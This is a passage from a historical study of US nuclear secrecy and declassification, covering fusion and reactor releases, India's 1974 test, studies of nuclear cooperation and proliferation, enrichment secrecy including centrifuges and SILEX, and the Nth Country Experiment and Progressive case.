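Within a year the AEC had abandoned the rule. In 1958 it declassified the costs of Project Sherwood, then a device called the Astron, which it wanted to exhibit at the second Geneva conference, and then the whole project, except for any device that used fusion reactions and had a weapons application. In 1959 it confirmed the release in a single line covering "all information on controlled fusion".

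The United States and Britain announced the decision together just before the conference opened in September 1958. Delegates submitted more than 2,000 papers, about twice as many as in 1955. American scientists showed several of their fusion machines in Geneva, and British and Soviet scientists described theirs. The three countries had tried similar ideas and met similar difficulties. Earlier that year British scientists had claimed to have produced fusion neutrons in their ZETA machine, but had to withdraw the claim. None of the three countries was close to a useful reactor, so each gave up little by publishing and could hope to learn from the others.

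The release of fusion research was therefore easier to justify than the release of fission reactor technology. Other countries learned from the reactor releases how to run a process that makes plutonium, whereas plasma physics in 1958 gave them no practical route to weapon material.

### The exceptions

The 1956 release left out information "primarily applicable" to military propulsion, to production reactors (which make plutonium and other materials for weapons), and to the Army's small transportable power reactors.

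The Navy's reactors were the hardest to separate from civilian ones. The first large American nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, grew out of the Navy's programme and used the same general type of reactor as its submarines. The merchant ship reactor that the AEC declassified in 1958 was also of this type. The work that made a reactor small, light and durable enough for a warship stayed secret. The AEC had withheld advances in shielding for submarines and aircraft on these grounds in 1950, and in 1957 it made the same exception for a civilian research reactor at Hanford in case its shield drew on military designs. In 1955 the AEC similarly released everything about the Army's reactors except seven kinds of information, including where the Army would put them, how to make their fuel and how to build a compact shield. By the end of the decade it had released all the information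 about several Army models.

In the 1950s the AEC disclosed only isolated facts about its production reactors, such as the power level of a new Hanford reactor that was to make electricity as well as plutonium. It did not release the nominal power of the older production reactors until 1968, or most of their output figures until 1989 and later. Anyone who knew how much plutonium the reactors had made could estimate the size of the American stockpile. This and the wording of the 1959 action on chemical processing suggest that the exceptions did more to conceal how much plutonium the United States had than how to make it. They kept useful intelligence from the Soviet Union but did little to hinder a country that wanted to make plutonium itself.

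Weapons information stayed classified, and one secret made it harder for outsiders to judge the whole policy. The AEC declassified the reprocessing of civilian fuel in 1956 but waited until 1967 to declassify the fact that plutonium from such fuel could be used in weapons. The government did not disclose until 1977 that it had successfully tested the idea. From 1956 to 1967, people debating the export of power reactors therefore had no official confirmation of the main danger.

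### India's route to its 1974 test

India's nuclear programme was older than Atoms for Peace, though India is the usual example of the policy going wrong. Weiss, in *India and the NPT*, traces the programme to 1944, when Bhabha, who had a Cambridge doctorate in physics, proposed a nuclear research institute. The institute opened at the end of 1945, and India passed its first atomic energy law in 1948. Weiss has no doubt that Bhabha was interested in weapons from the beginning, although this became apparent only some years later, when a new laboratory was founded at Trombay, near Mumbai.

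India received large-scale foreign help with its nuclear program in the mid-1950s. The Simons Centre for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation Research's *Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2016) dates Canada's provision of a research reactor at Trombay, later called CIRUS, to 1956. Canadian engineers based the reactor on their NRX reactor, which the wartime partners had kept partly secret in 1950 because some of its features were useful for designing production reactors. The United States supplied the heavy water that CIRUS needed to run. India promised both countries that it would use their help for peaceful purposes, but neither obtained the right to inspect the reactor.

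India finished building its own reprocessing plant at Trombay in 1964, using a process that the United States had published. An American firm also helped with the plans, and more than a thousand Indian scientists and engineers trained in the United States in the two decades after 1955.

In May 1974 India exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device. Leventhal (2005), in *CIRUS Reactor's Role in a U.S.-India Nuclear Agreement*, says that the plutonium came from the CIRUS reactor and that the American part in supplying its heavy water was secret until investigators uncovered it. He credits this discovery with producing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. NTI's *US Nuclear Cooperation* gives more of the credit to the test itself, and some to Congress's alarm when the American government tried to conclude nuclear agreements with Israel and Egypt a few months later. The test also led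 the United States to organise the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975, in which exporting countries agree on common conditions for their sales.

India would probably have sought a bomb without Atoms for Peace, given Bhabha's early interest, but it would have taken longer. The reactor and the heavy water were physical goods that Canada and the United States could have refused to send or sent with inspectors. Publication mattered most for the reprocessing plant, but trained engineers and an American firm also helped, so it is impossible to say how much the papers contributed by themselves.

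### Fuhrmann's agreements and Miller's reactors

In *Spreading Temptation*, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann (2009) tested whether civilian nuclear help generally leads to weapons, using a new dataset of more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced a security threat. This held even for help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. He supported the statistics with short case studies of India and Pakistan.

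His explanation has two parts, which he had set out in his 2008 dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*. Civilian help creates a body of nuclear scientists and officials, which makes a government more willing to consider a bomb. It also makes the bomb easier to build, because the government can divert equipment to military use or draw on the expertise its people have gained.

Fuhrmann's dissertation also reports a pattern that complicates this explanation. Countries already pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely than others to receive civilian nuclear technology, and countries that had formally renounced such weapons were less likely to. Suppliers seemed to care more about strengthening allies and balancing enemies than about preventing the spread of weapons. If governments that want a bomb also seek out nuclear agreements, then some of the link between agreements and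 weapons comes from their ambitions and not from the help. Statistical models can adjust for known threats and rivalries, but not easily for intentions that governments keep secret.

Nicholas Miller reached a nearly opposite conclusion by measuring something narrower. He asked whether countries with a nuclear energy programme, meaning a power reactor in operation or under construction, were more likely to seek or acquire weapons. His main data cover each country in each year from 1954 to 2000. He used Christopher Way's existing list to identify when weapons programmes began. He compared each year's reactors with weapons decisions in the following year, to reduce the risk of counting reactors built as cover for a bomb programme already under way. The results of his simplest comparisons follow.

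| What Miller compared | Countries without the reactors | Countries with them | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme, counting only operating power reactors | 0.25% (5,606 country-years) | 0.17% (592 country-years) | 0.70 |
| The same, counting reactors under construction as well | 0.20% (5,418 country-years) | 0.51% (780 country-years) | 0.10 |
| Share of weapons programmes since 1954 that produced a weapon | 3 of 8 | 4 of 9 | 0.58 |

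The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the reactors had no effect. Researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05, and none of these comparisons has one. The rate more than doubles in the middle row, but 0.51 per cent of 780 country-years is only four weapons programmes. Miller's data also place Iran in this group, although it had stopped work on its power reactor when its weapons programme began.

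Miller then ran nine regression models, three for each of three measures of an energy programme. Some controlled for wealth and industrial capacity, others for alliances, rivalries and type of government. Countries with energy programmes were less likely to seek weapons in seven of the models, but the effect was not clearly different from zero in any of the nine. In the model with economic controls that counted reactors under construction, an energy programme raised the odds of seeking weapons by 40 per cent, which could easily have been chance. Industrial capacity raised the odds about sevenfold in the same model.

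He also counted 28 countries that had energy programmes and never pursued weapons, among them Japan, Sweden and both Germanys. Five others had an energy programme before they began pursuing weapons (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan). Only Argentina had a power reactor running when it began, and scholars dispute whether it ever wanted a bomb.

Miller accepts that power reactors make a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that they also bring foreign attention and dependence. Intelligence agencies watch the purchases and the scientists, inspectors visit the sites, and a government caught cheating may lose the fuel it needs to generate electricity. Governments that wanted secrecy therefore often avoided power reactors. American intelligence underestimated Iraq in 1983 partly because analysts expected it to need a foreign reactor, preferably a power reactor.

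The rarity of weapons programmes weakens Miller's conclusion. His country-year data contain only about fifteen programme starts, so his tests could miss a real effect of moderate size. Miller accepts that the tests have limited statistical power, but points out that most of his estimates are small or negative, whereas the conventional view predicts a large positive effect. His comparison of success rates is more fragile because it depends on how North Korea is classified. North Korea had a power reactor under construction for about a year before foreign governments stopped the work. If it counts as a country with an energy programme, half of the countries with such programmes got the bomb, against 28.5 per cent of those without. Other scholars' lists of weapons programmes show no such advantage for countries with energy programmes.

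The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Fuhrmann counted agreements of every kind, including nuclear power agreements signed by more than twenty countries that never started building a power reactor. Miller deliberately excluded research reactors, including CIRUS, the source of India's plutonium. India still appears in his data because it was building power reactors when it began to pursue weapons. It is quite possible that training and research reactors bring a country closer to a bomb and that a power station adds little further risk, because it comes with inspectors and imported fuel.

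### Papers compared with plants and training

Neither study measures the effect of declassification. Both compare countries that received something with countries that did not, but every country could read the Geneva papers. If publication made a bomb a little easier to build for all of them, comparing countries would not reveal it. Comparing the years before and after 1956 would not isolate the effect either, because exports and training grew at the same time as publication.

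Better evidence comes from what would-be nuclear powers tried to buy. In the late 1950s Israel obtained French help to build a reactor and a reprocessing plant, although the basic chemistry was by then in print. In the 1970s, about twenty years after the Geneva conference, the United States tried to block or restrict foreign sales of reprocessing and enrichment technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. Miller judges that it succeeded at least partly in every case. South Korea and Taiwan never acquired nuclear weapons. Enrichment was still largely secret, so the demand for it proves little here. But the basic chemistry of reprocessing was public, and governments with capable engineers still wanted to buy a plant, or at least the help of people who had built one.

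North Korea is the best example of a country that may have used published reactor designs in place of much foreign help. Around 1980 it began secretly building a reactor suited to plutonium production, followed by a reprocessing plant. In 1994 a British minister told Parliament that the reactor had general similarities to British ones whose designs had appeared in technical journals, but that the government did not know whether North Korea had used them. If it did, it got from published designs much of the help that India had received from a foreign supplier. But North Korea had earlier received a small research reactor and training from the Soviet Union.

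These cases suggest that the releases of 1955 and 1956 saved determined governments time, but that supplied reactors, materials and training usually saved them more. Publication was harder to control afterwards, though, because the United States could attach new conditions to its exports but not to what foreign chemists had already learned from the Geneva papers. In 1978 Congress required countries that wanted American nuclear exports to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, including those they had built themselves, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted a similar rule in 1992. Such rules have force because most countries with power reactors depend on imports, so a government that refuses inspection could lose its fuel supply. When Miller wrote, thirty-one countries had working nuclear energy programmes and only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor.

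## Enrichment methods and private research kept secret, 1960 to 2001

A utility that bought an American power reactor around 1960 could read in the open literature how to design the reactor and reprocess its used fuel, but not how to enrich its uranium. The AEC enriched the uranium in its gaseous diffusion plants and told customers only what they needed for their accounts. The Department of Energy's list of declassification decisions shows that the AEC released a charge for enrichment in 1962. In 1966 and 1967 it also released the plants' capacity and costs from the start of 1967. These figures let a utility compare uranium with coal without learning how the plants worked.

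### Why enrichment stayed closed

The main argument for opening reactor technology did not apply to enrichment. In 1953 the AEC's director of classification told Congress that the United States had to release at least as much about reactors as other countries published, because withholding the same data was pointless. At that time only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain ran large enrichment plants, and none of them published how the plants worked. Few outsiders had a peaceful use for that knowledge as long as the AEC was willing to sell them enriched uranium.

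Enrichment is also a more direct route to a bomb than a reactor. An enrichment plant can produce weapon material by itself, whereas a reactor's owner needs a separate reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium.

Secrecy about the plants also hid the size of the American stockpile. The AEC kept the plants' pre-1967 output secret until 1973. In 1985 the Department of Energy declassified some operating figures for the diffusion plants from October 1980 onwards. It kept the older figures secret because they could have helped outsiders work out how much enriched uranium the country held. The department did not release a full breakdown of its past production of highly enriched uranium until 1998.

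### The methods the AEC gave away

In 1956 the AEC released information on civilian reactors and on two abandoned enrichment methods, thermal diffusion and electromagnetic separation. The Manhattan Project had used both methods, but gaseous diffusion proved cheaper. The AEC released everything about thermal diffusion. It had already released information on single electromagnetic units, and it now added the design and performance of whole plants.

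The AEC seems to have assumed that a method too expensive for the United States would be of little use to anyone else. That assumption is reasonable for companies, but a government that wants a bomb may not care what the uranium costs. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had secretly been building electromagnetic separators, with some help from the open American literature. Iraq had enriched only a small amount of uranium, far less than a weapon requires, which shows that much work remained even with the published information.

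For gaseous diffusion, the AEC released information on ordinary pumps, compressors and valves but protected the barrier, the porous material that separates the uranium isotopes. In 1966 it decided to allow publication of independent work on porous materials suitable for a barrier, provided that nobody had developed them for that purpose. A manufacturer of industrial filters could therefore describe a material that an AEC contractor might have had to keep secret.

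| Method | Main releases | What stayed secret |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal diffusion | Theory in 1955, everything in 1956 | Nothing |
| Electromagnetic | Single units in 1952, whole plants in 1956 | Little or nothing |
| Gaseous diffusion | Ordinary equipment from 1946, capacity and costs from 1966, some operating data in 1985 | Barrier technology |
| Gas centrifuge | General theory in 1946, budgets from 1971, plant costs in 1973, selected features from 1974 | Most of the detailed design |
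| Laser | Basic science and general descriptions in 1974, some plant costs in 1998 | The working details of promising processes |

### The centrifuge controls of 1960 and 1961

A gas centrifuge separates isotopes by spinning uranium in gaseous form at high speed. The Manhattan Project had tried the method and dropped it, and in 1946 the reviewers released its general theory. The 1948 guide kept experimental work and mechanical design secret for uranium and other heavy elements. For the next decade this restriction did little harm, because few people thought the centrifuge would ever compete with gaseous diffusion.

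Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer captured in 1945, helped to develop a simple and reliable centrifuge while a prisoner in the Soviet Union. After his release in 1956, he rebuilt it at the University of Virginia under an AEC contract and described it in an unclassified report in 1960. Groups in West Germany and the Netherlands were also working on centrifuges, and German industry had begun to take an interest.

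American officials worried that centrifuges could make weapon uranium cheaply in small plants that would be easy to hide. A gaseous diffusion plant is huge and uses as much electricity as a city. In 1960 the United States asked the West German and Dutch governments to classify their centrifuge research, and both agreed. The request was awkward for them because they wanted enriched uranium for their own reactors and did not want to depend on American supplies forever.

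Several American companies had begun to explore the centrifuge with their own money. A company that had never asked to see secret reports had not signed any promise to protect what it discovered, so the AEC extended its access permits to cover such companies. Under a rule that took effect on 20 April 1961, the terms of the permit applied to centrifuge work "irrespective of whether access to the Commission's Restricted Data information is desired". Companies that commented on the draft rule had questioned both the need for classification and the AEC's claim to their technical data.

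By 1963 the AEC's classification staff doubted that the permits were enough. Some companies had contracts to develop nuclear equipment abroad, and others were making devices that had non-nuclear uses but could also help produce weapon material. Many of their engineers had worked on secret AEC projects. The staff feared that if the AEC declassified the non-nuclear uses, more engineers from those projects would take their ideas to private industry.

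They therefore drafted a regulation for all privately produced Restricted Data, based on the born-secret reading of the Act. In 1965 a Justice Department lawyer replied that his department was "not completely satisfied" that the Act covered private information or authorised such a rule. The AEC's lawyers answered with the legislative history, and the commission published a draft in 1967. New York City's bar association objected that Congress had never considered private discoveries when it wrote the law. The commissioners were still unconvinced after another revision. In January 1969 they sent the question out for more legal study, and they never issued the regulation.

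### Open until it works

The AEC did settle one part of the problem in 1967, when it adopted a rule for new ways of separating isotopes. Research on a new method would be unclassified as long as the AEC was satisfied that the method had no "reasonable potential for the separation of practical quantities" of special nuclear material. Once the method had such potential, all further work on it would be Secret Restricted Data until the AEC specifically released it. The rule did not apply to gaseous diffusion or the centrifuge, which were already secret. When the AEC restated the rule in 1972, it also excluded methods it had already declassified, such as thermal diffusion.

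A university chemist in the 1970s might think of a new way to separate isotopes with light. At first, the rule would not treat her idea as born secret, so she could publish the theory, apply for grants and give part of the work to a foreign student. If the idea failed, as most such ideas do, she could publish that too.

In a public notice, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) instructed "any person" working on isotope separation to report when a process had been demonstrated, so that it could advise on classification. *Selected Energy Department Documents on Secrecy and Security Policy*, a collection kept by the Federation of American Scientists, dates the notice to 1 August 1972. If the AEC found that a researcher's method had reasonable potential, her further work on it would be secret. She would need a security clearance, and any foreign student would have to leave the project. At conferences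 she could discuss her old papers but not whether the method worked on a larger scale. Anyone abroad could read those papers and continue the work from there.

A scientist who stops publishing may reveal that her work has become secret. Early in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the best-known American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that their work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. Under the 1967 rule, a chemist who published steadily on a new separation method and then stopped might give a similar signal.

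The rule's wording also left much to the AEC's judgement. An amount of uranium that is useless to an electricity company may be enough for a weapon, and a government may use a process that is too expensive for any company, as Iraq later did in its electromagnetic programme. The researcher had to guess where the threshold lay, and had some reason to understate her results or report them late.

Even so, the alternatives were worse. Classifying the subject from the start would have made a lot of ordinary chemistry and optics secret, and waiting until somebody built a plant would have revealed the engineering, which other countries found hardest to reproduce. The AEC's rule made work secret at about the stage when a method became an engineering project. The rule works less well for a method whose main difficulty is the idea, because the idea is already in print by the time the method shows promise.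 The AEC had dropped its similar rule for fusion within a year, but it could not drop this one so easily, because a successful separation method would produce weapon material as well as reactor fuel.

In 1974 the AEC declassified the fact that it was interested in separating uranium isotopes by laser, along with general descriptions of the technique based on literature published by 1 July 1973. Papers on basic science, including how uranium absorbs light, were unclassified if they had no recognisable connection with successful separation. A measurement that a spectroscopy laboratory was free to publish could therefore be secret if it came from an enrichment project.

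### KMS Fusion

In late 1969, months after the commissioners had shelved the draft regulation on private data, a Michigan company called KMS Industries consulted the AEC about the company's research on controlled fusion. The AEC had released its work on fusion with magnetic fields a decade earlier but had kept secret any fusion device with a weapons application. KMS proposed to set off fusion in small amounts of fuel with short, powerful laser pulses. Officials believed that this research could also help in designing thermonuclear weapons, so on their reading of the law, a private company was producing Restricted Data with its own money.

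Without a regulation to apply, the AEC returned to the no-fund contract, which it had used in the 1950s. Under such a contract, the government pays nothing, but the company agrees to follow the government's security rules. This let the AEC bind companies legally without relying on the disputed reading of the Act. Companies had only limited freedom to refuse, because doing so would have risked a court case over whether they could use their own results. The AEC's general counsel had earlier advised that a regulation forcing private people to sign contracts would be "very unorthodox".

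The company's subsidiary, KMS Fusion, continued the research and announced in 1974 that it had produced fusion neutrons with a laser. It is less certain how much of its technology the government treated as secret. Bryan Siebert, a former director of the Department of Energy's classification office, recalled that officials had considered some of it classified, according to Secrecy News, a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists. Siebert also called Wikipedia's account of the case "inaccurate in many ways".

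### SILEX

An Australian company, Silex Systems, began developing the SILEX process (separation of isotopes by laser excitation) in 1992. In 1996 USEC, the corporation that had taken over the American government's enrichment business, bought the rights to evaluate and develop it.

USEC already had another laser process, which government laboratories had developed over many years. As the government prepared that process for commercial use, it gradually released technical details, including figures in 1998 for the cost and energy use of a production plant. USEC gave up on the process in 1999 and continued with SILEX. An agreement between the United States and Australia specifically covering SILEX came into force in 2000.

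On 26 June 2001 the government announced that it had classified part of the technology. The Department of Energy's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (2001) is a few sentences long. It names the two companies but does not say which "certain elements" of the process became Restricted Data, or why. Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) called the decision a highly unusual infringement of free speech and noted that critics had attacked such uses of the Atomic Energy Act as unconstitutional.

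Andrew Weston-Dawkes, then head of the department's classification office, told Secrecy News of at least one other case like SILEX, involving a different laser process. Secrecy News then corrected its earlier claim that SILEX was the only such case, a claim other writers have often made. Weston-Dawkes also said that officials had long approached private researchers whose work needed review. This is compatible with Quist's statement that the formal procedure was first used in June 2001, because the AEC and its successors had usually dealt with private work through contracts and quiet requests. Such cases leave little public trace, and nobody outside the government can say how many there have been.

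If the department still applied the 1967 test, its decision meant that it officially believed SILEX had a reasonable chance of producing useful quantities of enriched uranium. Other governments could infer this from the notice without learning any technical secrets. USEC later withdrew, but in 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed General Electric and Hitachi to build a SILEX plant in North Carolina. Arms control groups, including FAS, argued that the process posed special proliferation dangers and that the government should not encourage it. The companies never built the plant.

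### Whether secrecy slowed the spread of centrifuges

The centrifuge is the best test of enrichment secrecy because many countries wanted it and the restrictions lasted for decades. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp 2014) is the fullest study, covering the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT who had advised the State Department, concluded that nearly all states can build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or materials that export controls could stop. Secret studies by the American and British governments supported his conclusion.

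Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports Kemp's finding that fourteen countries had acquired centrifuges with very modest technical and human resources. He thought that many or most of today's developing countries could arguably muster the same. In his view, lack of access to technology held countries back at first but stopped doing so in the 1970s and 1980s, because ordinary industry had caught up with the centrifuge, which had stayed the same. According to MIT News, he also found that existing nonproliferation policies would not have stopped past centrifuge programmes.

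If Kemp's dates are right, the controls of 1960 could have made a difference for perhaps ten to twenty-five years. It is harder to say how much of the delay in those years came from secrecy. A country without good machine shops could not have built a centrifuge even from a full set of drawings, while a country with good ones might have managed with the theory published in 1946 and Zippe's report. Secrecy would have mattered most to countries in between, which had engineers but not enough of them to waste years on mistakes. Kemp's sample also includes only countries that tried, so it cannot show how many governments never started because the task looked too hard, and secrecy would have affected those governments most.

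The career of Abdul Qadeer Khan seems at first to count against Kemp's argument. In 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to pool their centrifuge work, which led to the enrichment company Urenco. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked from 1972 for one of Urenco's subcontractors, a Dutch engineering firm, and saw secret designs there. He took what he had learned, including the names of suppliers, back to Pakistan at the end of 1975, and within about ten years the country was making highly enriched uranium. His network later sold centrifuge technology to other governments. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) traces the technology's spread from the Netherlands to Pakistan and then to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

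Four governments got the basic machine from someone else, which is odd if it was so easy to develop. They may have wanted a tested design because it was quicker, or trusted a foreign drawing more than their own engineers. Either way, they valued information that secrecy was supposed to deny them, which suggests that secrecy did make their work harder.

The buyers' results support Kemp more than their purchases do. Iran bought drawings and parts from the network in 1987 but did not enrich uranium in a working group of centrifuges until 2006, although it had suspended the work for part of that time. Libya bought designs and thousands of components from 1997, and gave up its programme in December 2003 without ever running an enrichment plant. Stolen designs did not make up for a lack of skilled people and good organisation. Pakistan did much better with the same technology, but it had Khan,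 other capable engineers and a government that feared India's bomb.

Khan's case also shows a weakness in the classification Washington had asked of its allies. It stopped the Dutch and Germans from publishing their designs, but they still had to share them with partners and subcontractors to build plants, and each new firm added more people to vet. Khan got access through work his employer gave him, without having to break into a closed laboratory.

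On this evidence, secrecy probably delayed some centrifuge programmes in the 1960s and early 1970s, but had much less effect afterwards. Kemp argues that governments should put more effort into addressing why states want weapons and less into controlling technology, partly because a secret centrifuge plant is so hard to detect. His argument is strongest for basic centrifuges and weaker for more advanced ones or for laser processes such as SILEX, which few countries have mastered and where obtaining a secret design might still save a rival many years.

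American officials were slow to distinguish between old and new machines. The Department of Energy's list has no centrifuge release between 1948 and 1971, when the AEC began to disclose its spending on the programme. That year the AEC also declassified that the United States had no centrifuge pilot plant, and in 1972 it declassified that one of its test facilities was a pilot plant. It released cost figures in 1973, when the government was considering how to transfer enrichment to private companies, which would have needed the figures to raise money. Details of the machines themselves were released a few features at a time. FAS's *Department of Energy Declassification Decisions* shows that the department declassified selected American centrifuges of 1961 to 1967 only in October 2008, more than four years after Khan confessed on Pakistani television to selling the technology abroad.

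## Outsiders who worked out weapon information, 1964 to 1979

The releases of the 1940s and 1950s left weapon design almost entirely secret but made public much of the science that the first bomb designers had used. Officials did not know how much of the rest a capable outsider could work out from it. The government tested this in the 1960s, and a student and a magazine writer did so on their own initiative in the 1970s.

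### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California, one of the two American laboratories that design nuclear weapons, hired two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. It asked them to design a nuclear weapon using only published sources. The project was named after the "Nth country", a term intelligence analysts had begun to use after France became the fourth nuclear power in 1960, because they could no longer predict how many would follow. President Kennedy had warned in 1963 that there might be fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by the 1970s.

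The National Security Archive (2025), a private group that obtains and publishes government records, has collected what the government has released about the experiment. The participants had to design a weapon with a "militarily significant" yield, meaning that even a few such weapons would change a small country's foreign relations. They could use Livermore's computers and ask for unclassified technical help, but they had to avoid classified information. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, because a raised eyebrow could have revealed that an idea was right. They still needed security clearances, since any weapon design they produced would be "born classified".

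The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it took three. Robert Selden, another young physicist, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966 for a regular job at Livermore. The team had a complete first design by the end of 1965 and a final one a year later. In April 1967 it held a "hypothetical test" on paper. The participants counted about three person-years of effort in all.

They had chosen the harder of the two bomb types the United States used in 1945, partly because it had more potential for development and partly because it was more interesting. Two Livermore reviewers, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, called this a logical choice for a scientist but pointed out that a government might care more about quick results.

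The participants believed that their design was credible without a real test. Dobson and Selden spent months briefing cleared officials on the project at the AEC, the Central Intelligence Agency, the State Department and elsewhere, in the style of a television news programme. The State Department told officials in an announcement that the team had achieved a workable design. James Frank, an experienced weapon designer, edited the project's report. Dobson recalled decades later that, after the last briefing at Livermore, Frank told him the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

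The Department of Energy released part of the report in 1995. In 2003, two magazine and newspaper articles based on interviews with the participants made it famous. The National Security Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's* (2003) repeated their verdict that the experiment had succeeded.

*Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment* (Wellerstein, 2012) argues that nobody outside the government can know this. The department blacked out the report's conclusions, most of the design sections and even the list of published works the team had read. The few legible sentences of the reviewers' critique are unfavourable. Livermore's calculations, which used computer programs unavailable to the team, disagreed with the team's figures. The reviewers thought the team's confidence in the expected yield was "unwarranted". Wellerstein suspects the bomb would have produced a few kilotons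 at most, though he calls this a hunch. Frank's remark and the critique may both be accurate, because a bomb could fall well short of its designers' prediction and still be loosely comparable to Hiroshima.

Even a clear success would have supported only narrow conclusions. Frank told his audiences that the participants ranked in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, and he doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same. Unlike the wartime designers, they knew from the start that a bomb was possible, and they could read two decades of later publications. They also built nothing. One appendix estimated that the plants for making the plutonium would cost about $60 million to build and about $10 million a year to run, and would need several hundred employees. If the design was sound, weapon secrecy had added about three years of work for two or three people,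 who could have done it while others in this imaginary country built the reactor.

The participants were much less confident about the hydrogen bomb. They wrote that they saw no way to design a credible thermonuclear weapon without testing.

### John Aristotle Phillips's paper

In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a third-year physics student at Princeton, set out to show that an average student could design a workable atomic bomb on paper. He hoped this would persuade the government to guard plutonium better. He also needed a good mark in an arms control seminar taught by Harold Feiveson and the physicist Freeman Dyson, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Rally 'Round the Cannon*. Dyson agreed to advise him but said he would give him no classified information. Phillips worked from basic physics, books and declassified reports, and got an A.

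The paper showed that an undergraduate could find a good deal of relevant material in public sources and turn it into work that earned the top mark. Phillips later wrote that if he could design a bomb, almost any intelligent person could. But nobody built or tested his design, and the mark came from an arms control seminar, not a technical review. Wellerstein reports that critics of Phillips, like the Livermore reviewers assessing their own team, said that a designer with no test data has little reason to be confident that a weapon will perform as planned. Phillips was also less ordinary than he claimed, since he had studied physics at Berkeley and Princeton and had Dyson as his adviser.

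Time later added to the story, reporting that the government had to classify the paper and that Pakistani agents tried to kidnap its author. Strasser's earlier account in *National Insecurity* says only that Pakistani diplomatic officials contacted Phillips in 1977 to ask for a copy, and that he told the Central Intelligence Agency. The request is believable because Pakistan was then trying to build an enrichment plant with the help of designs Khan had stolen. But it is poor evidence that the paper was any good, because officials who ask for a document have usually not read it.

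### How Howard Morland gathered his material

Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had a degree in economics and had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. In 1978 the editors of *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly that sold about 40,000 copies, commissioned him to write about secrecy in nuclear weapons production. Morland and Samuel Day, the managing editor, thought that people who understood the weapons would argue about them more critically, and that this would help disarmament.

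Morland spent about six months researching the hydrogen bomb, using published material, visiting weapons plants and interviewing their employees. The Department of Energy allowed these visits, and he usually told people who he was and what he was working on. He had no clearance and had never had access to classified weapon documents, although somebody may have let a secret slip in conversation. At his request, Congressman Ronald Dellums sent the department a series of questions about plutonium production, and the department classified the questions.

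In early 1979 a draft reached George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. For years he had challenged his graduate students to design a workable hydrogen bomb, and none had succeeded. Rathjens urged the magazine not to publish, and when the editors refused, he sent the draft to the Department of Energy. The magazine also delivered a copy to the department on 27 February and asked it to check the draft's technical accuracy.

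Officials decided that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data. They offered to help rewrite those passages so that the rest could appear, but the magazine declined. On 8 March the government sued for an injunction under the Atomic Energy Act. The local federal judge, a friend of the magazine, stepped aside. Robert Warren, a judge in Milwaukee, took over and temporarily barred publication on 9 March.

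### Whether public facts can combine into a secret

Morland and his editors said that everything in the article was already public. The government replied that it contained a core of information that nobody had published before. The government also claimed that it could classify even public information if it became dangerous once "drawn together, synthesized and collated", as Warren (1979) put it in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*.

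The reasoning is plausible because published facts come mixed with guesses, errors and irrelevant material. Someone who wants to understand a weapon has to decide which facts matter and how they fit together, and Warren observed that Morland needed expertise to do this. A reader of the finished article would get the result without doing that work. Reviewers had already argued in the 1940s over whether collecting released facts in one volume did harm. The disagreement matters more in practice now that AI systems can search and combine published sources far faster than Morland could.

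The argument is hard to apply fairly. A writer without a clearance cannot know which combination of facts is secret, because only someone who already knows the secret can recognise it. If he asks, the reply may confirm his guess. The rule would also restrict careful writers most, since a muddled or mistaken combination of the same facts would endanger nobody.

Experts disagreed about whether Morland had combined public facts or found new ones. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the government's Argonne laboratory, swore that any competent physicist could derive the content of Morland's article from an encyclopedia entry by Edward Teller. Ray Kidder, a Livermore weapon designer, also disputed the government's technical claims. But the Nobel laureate Hans Bethe swore that the published literature did not reveal the article's concepts, and that he did not believe scientists outside government weapons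 programmes knew them.

Warren accepted Bethe's view. He concluded that the article contained concepts he could not find in public sources, and treated Morland's skill in combining known facts as a further reason for concern. His decision therefore does not establish that entirely public facts can become secret when combined, though writers often cite the case for that idea.

### The injunction of March 1979

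Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because making a hydrogen bomb takes a large, sophisticated industry, but he thought it could help a medium-sized country develop one faster by avoiding "blind alleys". He also noted that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb about twenty-six years after the first American one, and took this as a sign that the information was not easy to get. That inference is weak, because only six countries had openly exploded any nuclear device by 1979, so the low number mainly reflects how few were in a position to try.

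In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam. Warren said that case was different because the papers were historical, the government had shown little more than possible embarrassment, and no specific statute had applied. The Atomic Energy Act did apply here, and Warren read its ban on communicating Restricted Data to cover printing it in a magazine. An article in the New York Law Journal objected that national security statutes typically distinguish communicating from publishing, and that the government had lost the same argument over the Pentagon Papers. Warren also said he would have been justified in granting the injunction even without the Act.

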